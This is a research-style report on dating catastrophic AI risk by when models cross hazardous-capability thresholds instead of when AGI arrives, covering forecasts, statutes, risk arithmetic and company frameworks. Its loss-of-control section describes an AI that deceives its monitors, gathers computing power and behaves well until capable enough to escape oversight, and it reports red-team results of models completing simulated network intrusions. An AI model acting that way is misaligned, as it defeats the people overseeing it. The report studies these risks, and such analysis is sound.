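# Dating catastrophic AI risk by hazardous capability rather than by the arrival of AGI

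## Two ways to date catastrophic risk from AI

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability. The best-known timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Companies, investors and governments consult these forecasts partly to judge how long the world has before AI could cause a catastrophe. Those who use them this way assume that the danger begins with AGI or soon after, so a planner who expects AGI in 2050 would conclude that the danger is more than twenty years away.

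The other approach starts the clock with the first model that can do one particular dangerous thing, such as guiding an untrained person towards a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended networks on its own. That model may be poor at a great deal else. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, hold that dangerous capabilities may arrive before AGI under any definition of the term. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already work on this assumption, since each company's safety framework links stricter precautions to specific capabilities and not to general intelligence. (Language models drafted most of the review and the human researchers checked it. Its value lies in the literature it collects, as it contains no new measurements.)

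AGI became the usual starting point for dating catastrophic risk because a system that can do nearly all intellectual work can presumably do the harmful parts too, including parts that nobody has thought to list. It could also do AI research, and so speed up the arrival of still more capable systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, states the underlying premise that more capable systems create risks on a larger scale. That premise can hold even if capability grows unevenly across fields, and much of the case for dating risk by hazardous capability rests on evidence that it does grow unevenly.

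### Hazard, threshold and uplift

Safety engineers distinguish hazards from risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) adopts definitions in which a hazard is a potential source of harm, while a risk also includes the events that might follow, their consequences and their likelihood. A dam above a town is a hazard once water rises behind it, but the risk to the town also depends on the dam's condition and how many people live below. Chin treats a model's capabilities as the hazard, because the same biological knowledge can serve medical research or a weapon. The pathway for weapons has three steps: a model with the capability exists, somebody releases an agent, and many people are injured or die.

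There are three dates to distinguish: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built the model; when many people can use a model that has it; and when a catastrophe becomes likely, which also depends on whether anyone who wants to kill on a large scale tries and succeeds. Sarma and colleagues divide AGI forecasts in a similar way, into the existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products and its measurable effect on society. The gaps can be long. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster, though, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. The RAND researchers would focus on the first stage for safety and security measures, because a dangerous capability can matter before most people have access to it.

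A capability threshold is a written description of what a model must be able to do before its developer or a regulator treats it as dangerous in one domain. The crossing date is the day a model first meets that description. Many thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much AI improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with other tools, such as the internet. A model that only repeats information found in any library provides very little uplift. Novice uplift lets untrained people do what experts can already do, and expert uplift lets experts do something new or more harmful.

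Most of the models in this debate are general-purpose chatbots and agents trained mainly on text and code. Biological design tools are specialised models trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict or design molecules or genomes. Such a tool could become hazardous without bringing AGI any closer, and a forecast of AGI would not reflect its progress.

### How large a catastrophe

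People use the word "catastrophe" for events that differ in size by a factor of millions. Two American statutes set thresholds at the low end of that range. One is California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or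 user.

New York's legislators adopted the same figures and kinds of conduct in the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the Californian phrase replaced an earlier term in New York's law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

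Neither definition refers to general intelligence, so both legislatures have in effect chosen the second approach, though the details narrow it in ways that affect the dating. The cyber clause covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight, so on a plain reading it excludes a cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model step by step. Both laws also exclude information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, which reflects the idea of uplift. Both apply only to models trained on broad data, designed for general output and built with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a specialised tool trained on protein sequences alone would seem to fall outside them.

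Expert surveys on AI and epidemics use a far higher threshold of more than 100,000 deaths. Chin reserves the term for harm on the order of several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global political order. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people, and recovery remains possible. They use "existential risk" for larger harms from which humanity could not recover.

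Two forecasters who agree on everything about AI can still give different years for a catastrophe, sometimes very different ones, depending on which of these scales they use. For example, an autonomous attack that destroyed $1 billion of equipment and hurt nobody would meet the Californian definition but would not count in a survey about 100,000 deaths.

### When forecasters expect AGI

AGI dates have the same problem, and they vary widely. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) contains the most carefully worded recent forecast. It reports a survey, run between 20 April and 11 May 2026, of a standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in predicting world events. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical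 occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

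Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived is somewhat after 2050. The dates also refer to a product that a majority of experts recognise as AGI and that is on sale at a tolerable price. A laboratory could have the same abilities in-house well before then.

The forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of many volunteers, is much earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that its median was about 2033 in early 2026, down from about 2070 in 2020. But Metaculus forecasts a different event. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* explains that the Metaculus definition of AGI includes robotics, which lags behind other abilities, so meeting it may be harder than doing remote office work. In other ways the definition is too loose. It leaves out long projects and new scientific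 insight, so a model could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a narrower milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published on 10 November, every author expects this point in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Earlier in the year Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance before 2029. They revised their forecasts because of an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, and a guess about AI's contribution. The estimate is that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and the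 guess is that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This is a large revision to base on one estimate and one guess, and the group admits that it published quickly and that its modelling may contain errors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of forecasts for the next twelve months with an extremely vague one, "AGI 2027", and does not define AGI. Lee (2026) objects in a Korean commentary, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, that nobody will know how to score it. Benaich does grade his own forecasts, and of his ten from the year before, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

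Forecast dates can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and asked about the future in two ways. In the summary by Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A newcomer could easily take these for the same event, but the dates are 69 years apart, a much larger gap than the one between the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the superforecasters. Definitions do not explain all the disagreement, however. The RAND researchers add that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

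Past predictions give some evidence of which forecasters to discount. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored earlier predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised in six months took six to eighteen. The Forecasting Research Institute survey contains a small example of experts underestimating progress. They predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey had closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

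This is a reason to treat 2050 as late, though 18 months is too short a record to tell us much about events decades away. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, which tracks individual forecasters, also shows their dates moving back and forth: earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026.

### Why an uneven model can be dangerous

Researchers call AI abilities "jagged" when a model excels in some fields and struggles in others. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure this in October 2025. They divided human cognition into ten domains and scored models against a well-educated adult. Sarma and colleagues report the totals as 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, with critical weakness in long-term memory. Newer models have since appeared, but the example shows how a total can hide risk. Poor long-term memory lowers a score for general intelligence but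 does much less to protect people from a user who needs good answers to a few hard technical questions.

A little notation makes the point general. Let t_i be the date on which a model first reaches professional level in field i. A demanding definition of AGI requires every field, so AGI arrives only when the slowest one does:

T_AGI = max(t_1, t_2, …, t_n)

The first dangerous capability needs only one field from the hazardous subset H:

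T_hazard = min(t_i), for i in H

If the fields in H are among those that AGI requires, T_hazard cannot be later than T_AGI. The more uneven the AI's abilities, the wider the gap may be. The inequality depends on where people set the bar. AGI could come first if a weapon requires more than professional skill, or if it requires laboratory work by hand, which a definition of AGI limited to non-physical tasks leaves out.

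An attack is a long chain of different tasks, and a model with serious weaknesses would probably fail at one of them if it had to act alone. In misuse, however, a person can supply whatever the model lacks, such as patience, money, a pair of hands or a memory of last week's work, so the model has to be good only at the part where the person is stuck. Grey and Segerie similarly describe the danger as AI removing bottlenecks, so that one motivated actor could accomplish what used to take teams of experts.

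### The case for keeping the AGI date

That reply does not carry over to loss of control, in which AI systems pursue ends their developers did not intend and people can no longer stop them. In this case, no human accomplice supplies the abilities the system lacks. A system that meant to escape oversight would have to deceive the people who monitor it, obtain computing power, defend its position and keep a plan going for a long time, and a weakness in any of these might give it away. General ability is arguably what makes loss of control a serious threat. Grey and Segerie accordingly separate misuse from misalignment, and they discuss systems that behave well until they are capable enough to do otherwise, as well as systems that improve themselves faster than humans can understand. Chin likewise lists sudden and gradual loss of control separately from weapons and cyber offence.

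People who think this way also tend to care most about harms from which there is no recovery, so they consider a billion-dollar incident the wrong event to date. Some expect the decisive period soon. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has said AI systems could take over within six to twelve months on the current course. Mowshowitz considers it realistic, although unlikely, that humanity loses control over its future during 2027. Another argument for using an AGI date is that it at least allows for dangers nobody foresaw, which a list of dangerous capabilities leaves out.

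Even so, many of these forecasters watch for a narrower milestone than AGI, a superhuman AI researcher. As Lifland and colleagues use the term, such a system need not outperform accountants or lawyers, and it could exist years before most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel agreed that AGI had arrived. Sarma and colleagues note that Anthropic already lists autonomous AI research as a capability threshold, and California's legislators group evasion of control with weapons and cyberattacks. Loss of control can therefore have its own crossing date. Forecasters still dispute how long an AI that could replace every researcher at an AI company would stay weak at other work. If it used its skill to remove its own weaknesses within months, the first dangerous capability in that domain and AGI would arrive at almost the same time, and a forecaster could use either date with little error.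 If the weaknesses persisted, or if the expert panel's median of 2050 proved right, the two dates could be decades apart.

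## How a risk date is calculated from dangerous capabilities

The gap between the two dates matters more if a catastrophe is likely in each year between them, but the crossing date alone isn't enough to estimate that likelihood. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon causes no harm while it stays on its developer's servers. Several other things have to happen before it leads to a catastrophe, and risk analysts usually estimate the probability of each one separately and multiply them.

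### From a capability to a catastrophe

The chain has five steps. First, a model crosses a capability threshold in one domain. Second, people outside the company gain access to that model or to a rival that matches it. Third, someone uses it to attempt mass harm. Fourth, the attempt succeeds. Fifth, the harm is large enough to meet the forecaster's definition of a catastrophe. The forecaster estimates the probability of each step assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

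Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, work out the later steps in detail for SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They multiply the number of people or groups who might attack, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds at every stage, and the damage from each successful attack. They count attackers and attempts separately because AI might lead new people to attack and might also let existing attackers work faster. They first estimate each number for a world without AI, then estimate how much AI changes it. They also quote a simpler formula from Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, which multiplies the chances that a capability exists, that someone misuses it and that the misuse causes harm.

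A dated forecast needs the probability of at least one catastrophe in a year. If people make N attempts, and each independently has a chance q of ending in catastrophe, then:

annual probability = 1 − (1 − q)^N

Suppose, for illustration, that there is one attempt a year with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. If AI doubles the number of attempts and makes each five times as likely to end in catastrophe, the annual probability rises from 0.1% to about 1%. The risk can therefore grow tenfold without any one step becoming ten times easier.

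Different kinds of evidence bear on each step:

| Step | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| A model crosses the threshold | Benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), red-teaming (experts trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a model) and uplift studies |
| Access spreads | Release policies, tests of safeguards, and how quickly rival models catch up |
| Somebody attempts mass harm | Base rates, historical cases and incident reports |
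| The attempt succeeds | Uplift studies, realistic simulations and past attacks |
| The harm reaches catastrophic scale | Past disasters, damage models and expert judgement |

Benchmarks are cheap to run on every new model, but they measure only capability. Murray and colleagues consider red-teaming and uplift studies more comprehensive, though expensive and soon out of date. They also found too few reported AI incidents for statistical analysis. Converting even a precise benchmark score into a probability therefore depends on expert judgement. For example, they ask experts how likely a criminal group would be to write working malware if its model could solve a particular task and nothing harder. Their method also estimates average damage, and they warn that it probably understates the total when a few rare events cause most of the harm. This is a serious limitation for dating catastrophes,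 which requires knowing how often damage is extreme.

Access is even harder to quantify. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a multiplier, set at 1 for a model that the public can use through its developer's online service. Restricted access lowers the multiplier, and open weights can raise it because anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards. The researchers chose these values as illustrations and rate the evidence for them as the weakest in their cyber model. They found too little evidence to propose any numerical threshold for biology.

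OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold concerns what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's concerns the additional harm to expect from it. A forecaster who estimated when a model would cross Google DeepMind's threshold, and then discounted for the chance that anyone attempts or completes an attack, would be discounting twice, because the expected harm already reflects that chance.

### The earliest-crossing rule

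The first dangerous capability arrives on the earliest of the domains' crossing dates. Since nobody knows those dates, a forecaster has to work with probabilities. The earliest date falls after year t only if no domain has crossed by then, so:

P(first crossing by year t) = 1 − P(no domain has crossed by year t)

Three hypothetical domains, A, B and C, have 40%, 25% and 10% chances of crossing a danger threshold by a given year. If they are independent, the chance that none has crossed is 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.90, or 40.5%, so the chance that at least one has is 59.5%. If they are fully nested, so that B never crosses before A and C never crosses before B, the chance that at least one has crossed is 40%, the same as for A alone.

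In the independent case, each domain has less than a 50% chance of crossing by that year, but it is more likely than not that at least one will. Using the earliest of the three domains' median dates therefore gives too late a date, unless the domains are nested.

If a single general ability drove progress everywhere, we would expect the capability thresholds to be nested. Each would sit at a fixed point on one scale, and models would reach the lowest first, so we would know the order even if we did not know how fast models were improving. Real general-purpose models are at least somewhat like this, because developers build the same model for chemistry and hacking, and more computing power or a better training method tends to improve both.

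If the domains share an unknown pace of progress, the chance of at least one crossing falls between the two extremes. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and the chances for A, B and C are 70%, 45% and 18% if progress is fast and 10%, 5% and 2% if it is slow. These average to the same 40%, 25% and 10%. If the domains are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one crossing is about 51%.

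Model scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) examined 96 versions of recent models, all scored on the same twelve benchmarks, and found that every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single underlying dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores.

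Epoch AI cautions that some of this correlation only reflects release dates, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. Two fields can both improve every year without being dependent in the sense that matters here, which is that a model ahead of schedule in one is also ahead in the other. Zhu's adjustment for release date comes closer to testing this dependence. It lowered the leading factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation from 74.5% to about 60%, so much of the pattern remained. However, Zhu compared models of varying strength at one point in time, and none of the twelve benchmarks tests a hazardous skill.

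*Safetywashing* (2024) reports how closely language models' general ability correlates with their scores on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks. The correlations were 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity, with the signs reversed because the published scores fall as hazardous knowledge rises. However, answering such questions is much easier than helping someone carry out an attack, and those practical skills may not rise together as closely.

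Some signs also suggest that models' abilities are becoming less closely correlated. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one general factor explained 92% of the variation across four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The later group contained only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single scale of capability but notes that one number cannot fully describe them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies a smaller second dimension, on which models that are good at agentic tasks tend to be weaker at vision and mathematics. A developer that concentrated on agents might therefore cross a cyber threshold early without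 being ahead in biology.

For general-purpose models, the probability in the invented example is probably between 40% and 59.5%. Biological design tools are more likely to be independent, since their developers train them separately. Even strongly correlated capabilities need not reach their thresholds at the same time, because one threshold may be far harder to reach than another.

### Adding up the years

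The next step is to turn a crossing date into a cumulative risk. Let h0 be the annual probability of catastrophe before the crossing and h1 the annual probability after it. To avoid a catastrophe altogether, the world has to get through every year without one, so over n0 years before the crossing and n1 years after it:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − h0)^n0 × (1 − h1)^n1

If crossing a dangerous capability threshold raises the annual probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, and AGI arrives nine years later, the cumulative risk over those nine years is 1 − 0.99^9, or about 8.6%. A forecaster who kept the rate at 0.1% would get 0.9%. If the crossing date is uncertain, the forecaster can repeat the calculation for each possible date and weight the results by each date's probability. If the crossing is equally likely to come nine years before AGI or at the same time, the cumulative risk is 4.8%.

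The same formula gives a date once the planner decides how much cumulative risk is too much. At 1% a year, cumulative risk reaches 5% about five years after the crossing and passes 50% after 69 years. At 0.1% a year, it would take 51 years to reach 5%. People who agree on every input can therefore give very different dates for when a catastrophe becomes "likely" if they have different levels of cumulative risk in mind.

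*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) uses a similar model to assess whether faster science is worth the danger. Annual risk in the model jumps once biotechnology allows small groups to engineer deadly viruses, beginning what Clancy calls the "time of perils". To check whether forecasters expect such a period, Clancy converted a tournament's long-range forecasts into annual rates for an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity. The superforecasters' figures implied 0.04% a year up to 2030 and 0.06% from 2030 to 2050, while the subject experts' implied 0.18% and 0.35%. Neither group expected close to a tenfold jump. Clancy considers this weak evidence because there were only 14 biosecurity experts and the disagreements were larger than most of the changes. The forecasts were also about biotechnology in general.

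Other forecasters spread the risk evenly over time. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) takes a survey estimate of a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic kills more than a billion people by 2100 and converts it to roughly 0.1% a year, or 2.3% by 2042. It acknowledges that the constant rate is "doubtless wrong". If AI makes attacks easier, an even spread puts too much of the risk before AI reaches the dangerous capability and too little after.

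### Gradual ability, dependence and defences

Treating risk as a sudden jump is a simplification, since AI ability grows gradually. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study by SaferAI, tested this on one stage of a cyberattack. The starting figure for the chance that a criminal group would develop and deploy working malware was 25% without AI. Experts put it at 30–35% with the models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest problems in a set of hacking challenges. The estimates rose gradually, though only seven experts answered every question and they disagreed widely.

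If the annual probability in the invented case rose steadily from 0.1% to 1% over the nine years, the cumulative risk would be 4.8% rather than 8.6%. A sudden jump halfway through gives almost the same result, so the formula still works if the crossing date marks the middle of the rise. If a developer announced a crossing at the first sign of danger, that date would be too early to use in the formula.

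Multiplying the steps can also give an inaccurate estimate when they depend on one another. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people may attempt an attack when success is likelier, and that their model leaves this out. Suppose two situations are equally likely, one with a single attempt a year at a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and the other with three attempts a year at 0.5% each. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average chance gives 0.6% a year, but the true average is 0.8%. Dependence can also make the estimate too high. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies SaferAI's method to cyberattacks, notes that partial failure at one stage can make it harder to evade defences later, an effect that a model misses if it records each stage only as success or failure.

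Defences and delays change the rate. If better defences halved the 1% annual rate after three years, the nine-year risk would fall from 8.6% to 5.8%. If the capability took two years to spread beyond its developer and the rate rose only then, the risk would be 7.0%.

Uncertainty about the rate matters more than any of these corrections. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, where there is little historical evidence. A band of 0.3% to 3% a year gives a nine-year risk of 2.7% to 24%. The calculation is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for producing a single reliable figure.

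### When the AGI date gives the same answer

Dating catastrophic risk from the arrival of AGI omits the risk from models that cross a dangerous capability threshold earlier. For small probabilities, the omitted risk is roughly the increase in the annual probability of catastrophe after the crossing, multiplied by the years between the crossing and AGI. It is zero if the two arrive together or if the crossing doesn't raise the probability, perhaps because the developer keeps the model inaccessible or because nobody who wants to cause mass deaths tries to use it. It may be too small to matter if AGI follows within months and brings a much larger danger.

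AGI still matters to the calculation because it may change the annual rate again. Clancy allows that advanced AI could remove the threat of biological weapons, or that AI could destroy or disempower humanity. The post-crossing rate then applies only until AGI arrives, so a later expected AGI date means more years at that rate. If a crossing in 2026 raised the annual probability to 1%, the cumulative risk before AGI would be about 1% if AGI were expected in 2027 and about 21% if it were expected in 2050.

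## What counts as crossing a dangerous threshold

The date a threshold is crossed depends on how the threshold is worded, and each leading AI company writes its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI said it would revise the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August 2026, but the next month it still used the 2025 wording to judge its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and had amended it four times by 8 July, when version 3.4 took effect. Google DeepMind set out its thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

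### Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI's two levels are High, for capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical, for capabilities that could create unprecedented new ones. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The High level is therefore mainly about when people get access to a capability, while the Critical level is about when the capability exists.

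By "severe harm" OpenAI means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 300 people would therefore be catastrophic under California's law but too small to meet OpenAI's definition.

The three companies' thresholds for biological weapons, most of which also cover chemical ones, differ in whom the model helps and what it helps them do:

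| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | A highly dangerous new threat, or the whole production of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
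| Anthropic CB-2 (April 2026) | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | Damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

OpenAI's High, Anthropic's CB-1 and Google DeepMind's level are similar, and Anterola and colleagues, who collected the wording, think a common standard is most feasible in this area. Models could still cross these thresholds on different dates. OpenAI's depends on whether the model enables a novice to create a known threat, while Anthropic's depends on whether it would "significantly help" someone both create or obtain a weapon and deploy it. A model that was excellent at helping with production but useless for deployment might reach High but not CB-1. A model might instead reach only CB-1 if it helped a little at every stage but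 still left the novice without a working weapon.

OpenAI's Critical and Anthropic's CB-2 thresholds mostly concern expert uplift and novel weapons. Experts already have the knowledge that novices lack, so a general-purpose model has to provide more advanced knowledge to help them. We might expect such a model to cross the novice threshold first, although a specialised design tool could help an expert and be useless to a novice.

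Whether a model has crossed a threshold can depend on how literally the threshold is read. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the safety report that accompanied the model, Anthropic conceded that on a literal reading of the CB-2 threshold, Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help to people working on novel weapons. It still judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because it thought the literal reading did not match the risks the policy was written for.

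Anthropic changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold in May. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change, a model now has to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it is a large change for anyone dating the risk, because several models had crossed CB-2 by April on a literal reading of the old text, and the new text requires a far more capable model. The revision is defensible, because a threshold that any useful scientific assistant would cross does not distinguish the dangerous ones. But outsiders will find it hard to trust a crossing date if the company rewrites the threshold just as its models meet the literal wording.

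The upper threshold had moved before that. The CB levels replaced broader ones for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* summarises the 2024 version, in which models that could help develop such weapons required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy records that in March 2025 the company added a higher threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Over about fourteen months, the test for the most dangerous models changed from helping states to helping teams with expert support, and then to replacing the world's best specialists.

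The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has said it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it.

### Measuring ability or measuring harm

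A model reaches OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Google DeepMind's level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale".

Testers can check in a laboratory whether a model meets OpenAI's threshold. Applying Google DeepMind's also requires estimating the damage from the attacks that would follow and comparing it with a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model can therefore meet OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. For example, a model might be able to automate a serious attack but be available only to a few dozen vetted defenders.

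A capability-based threshold, such as OpenAI's, is easier to date, but the date is a poor guide to when anyone will be hurt. An outcome-based threshold, such as Google DeepMind's, is closer to what a planner wants to know, though its date can move for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a change in release policy. A model that had crossed such a threshold could even drop back below it if defences improved enough.

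OpenAI's definition joins two abilities with "or", so a model crosses the threshold as soon as it has either one, rather than when it has both. In practice, a system can show one ability without the other. TitanCA, an automated system, found 203 confirmed and previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. Anterola and colleagues count this as autonomous discovery but not as the ability to carry out a whole intrusion against a hardened target.

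Uplift also needs a baseline. In biology, OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. If the baseline were instead the best rival model of the day, a second company could build an equally dangerous model and measure no uplift from it. OpenAI does take rivals into account when setting safeguards. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it says so publicly, and that it stays more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The previous rule barred the release of any model above "medium" risk. The new rule doesn't change the date a model crosses the threshold, but it makes that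 date a poorer guide to when the public will get access.

Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold after it was rewritten in February 2026. The 2025 version had mentioned sophisticated cyberattacks but left the exact threshold open. The rewrite dropped the category, and none of the changes Anthropic listed up to the end of May restored it. Anterola and colleagues show the effect with two models from April, both tested on a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classed it as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten and, in the researchers' view, also met OpenAI's definition of High, but it triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy.

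### Chemical, radiological and nuclear hazards

OpenAI puts chemistry and biology in one category and uses its biological tests as the indicator for both, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. The date on which a model crosses the category's threshold therefore depends on its results in biological tests. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology could become dangerous without the tests showing it.

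OpenAI no longer tracks nuclear and radiological capabilities the way it tracks biological ones. In April 2025 it moved them to its "Research Categories", which cover dangers that it studies but for which it has not set High or Critical levels. It argued that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that anyone trying to build a weapon faces large physical barriers, including access to fissile material. It still expected nuclear risks to be substantially more severe and promised to prioritize research on them. It continues to train its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons.

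In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it complies with Californian and European law. This framework covers all four CBRN hazards, including nuclear. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks, so the company assesses nuclear risk for regulators but has not published a nuclear threshold that a model could cross on a particular day.

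Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 cover only chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's level covers all four hazards together, so if Google DeepMind announced that a model had reached it, an outsider would not know from the level alone which kind of weapon was the problem.

### "Has crossed" and "cannot rule out"

A company can say that a model has crossed a threshold, or it can take the same precautions because it cannot rule that out. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the second reason when they first applied their novice-level biological thresholds in 2025. Anthropic's older rules encouraged this. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model under its ordinary standard only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so a model that was merely close needed the stricter safeguards.

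A precautionary declaration can come well before the real crossing, and nobody knows by how much. The gap depends partly on the quality of the tests. If every new model gets nearly full marks on an easy test, the company can no longer use that test to show that its models are safe, long before it has any evidence that they are dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic described a similar difficulty with its threshold for automated AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

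Testing can also date the crossing too late. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. A model that fails every attempt at one computing budget might also succeed at a larger one. On the simulated network, performance improved by up to 59% when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, and they saw no sign of levelling off.

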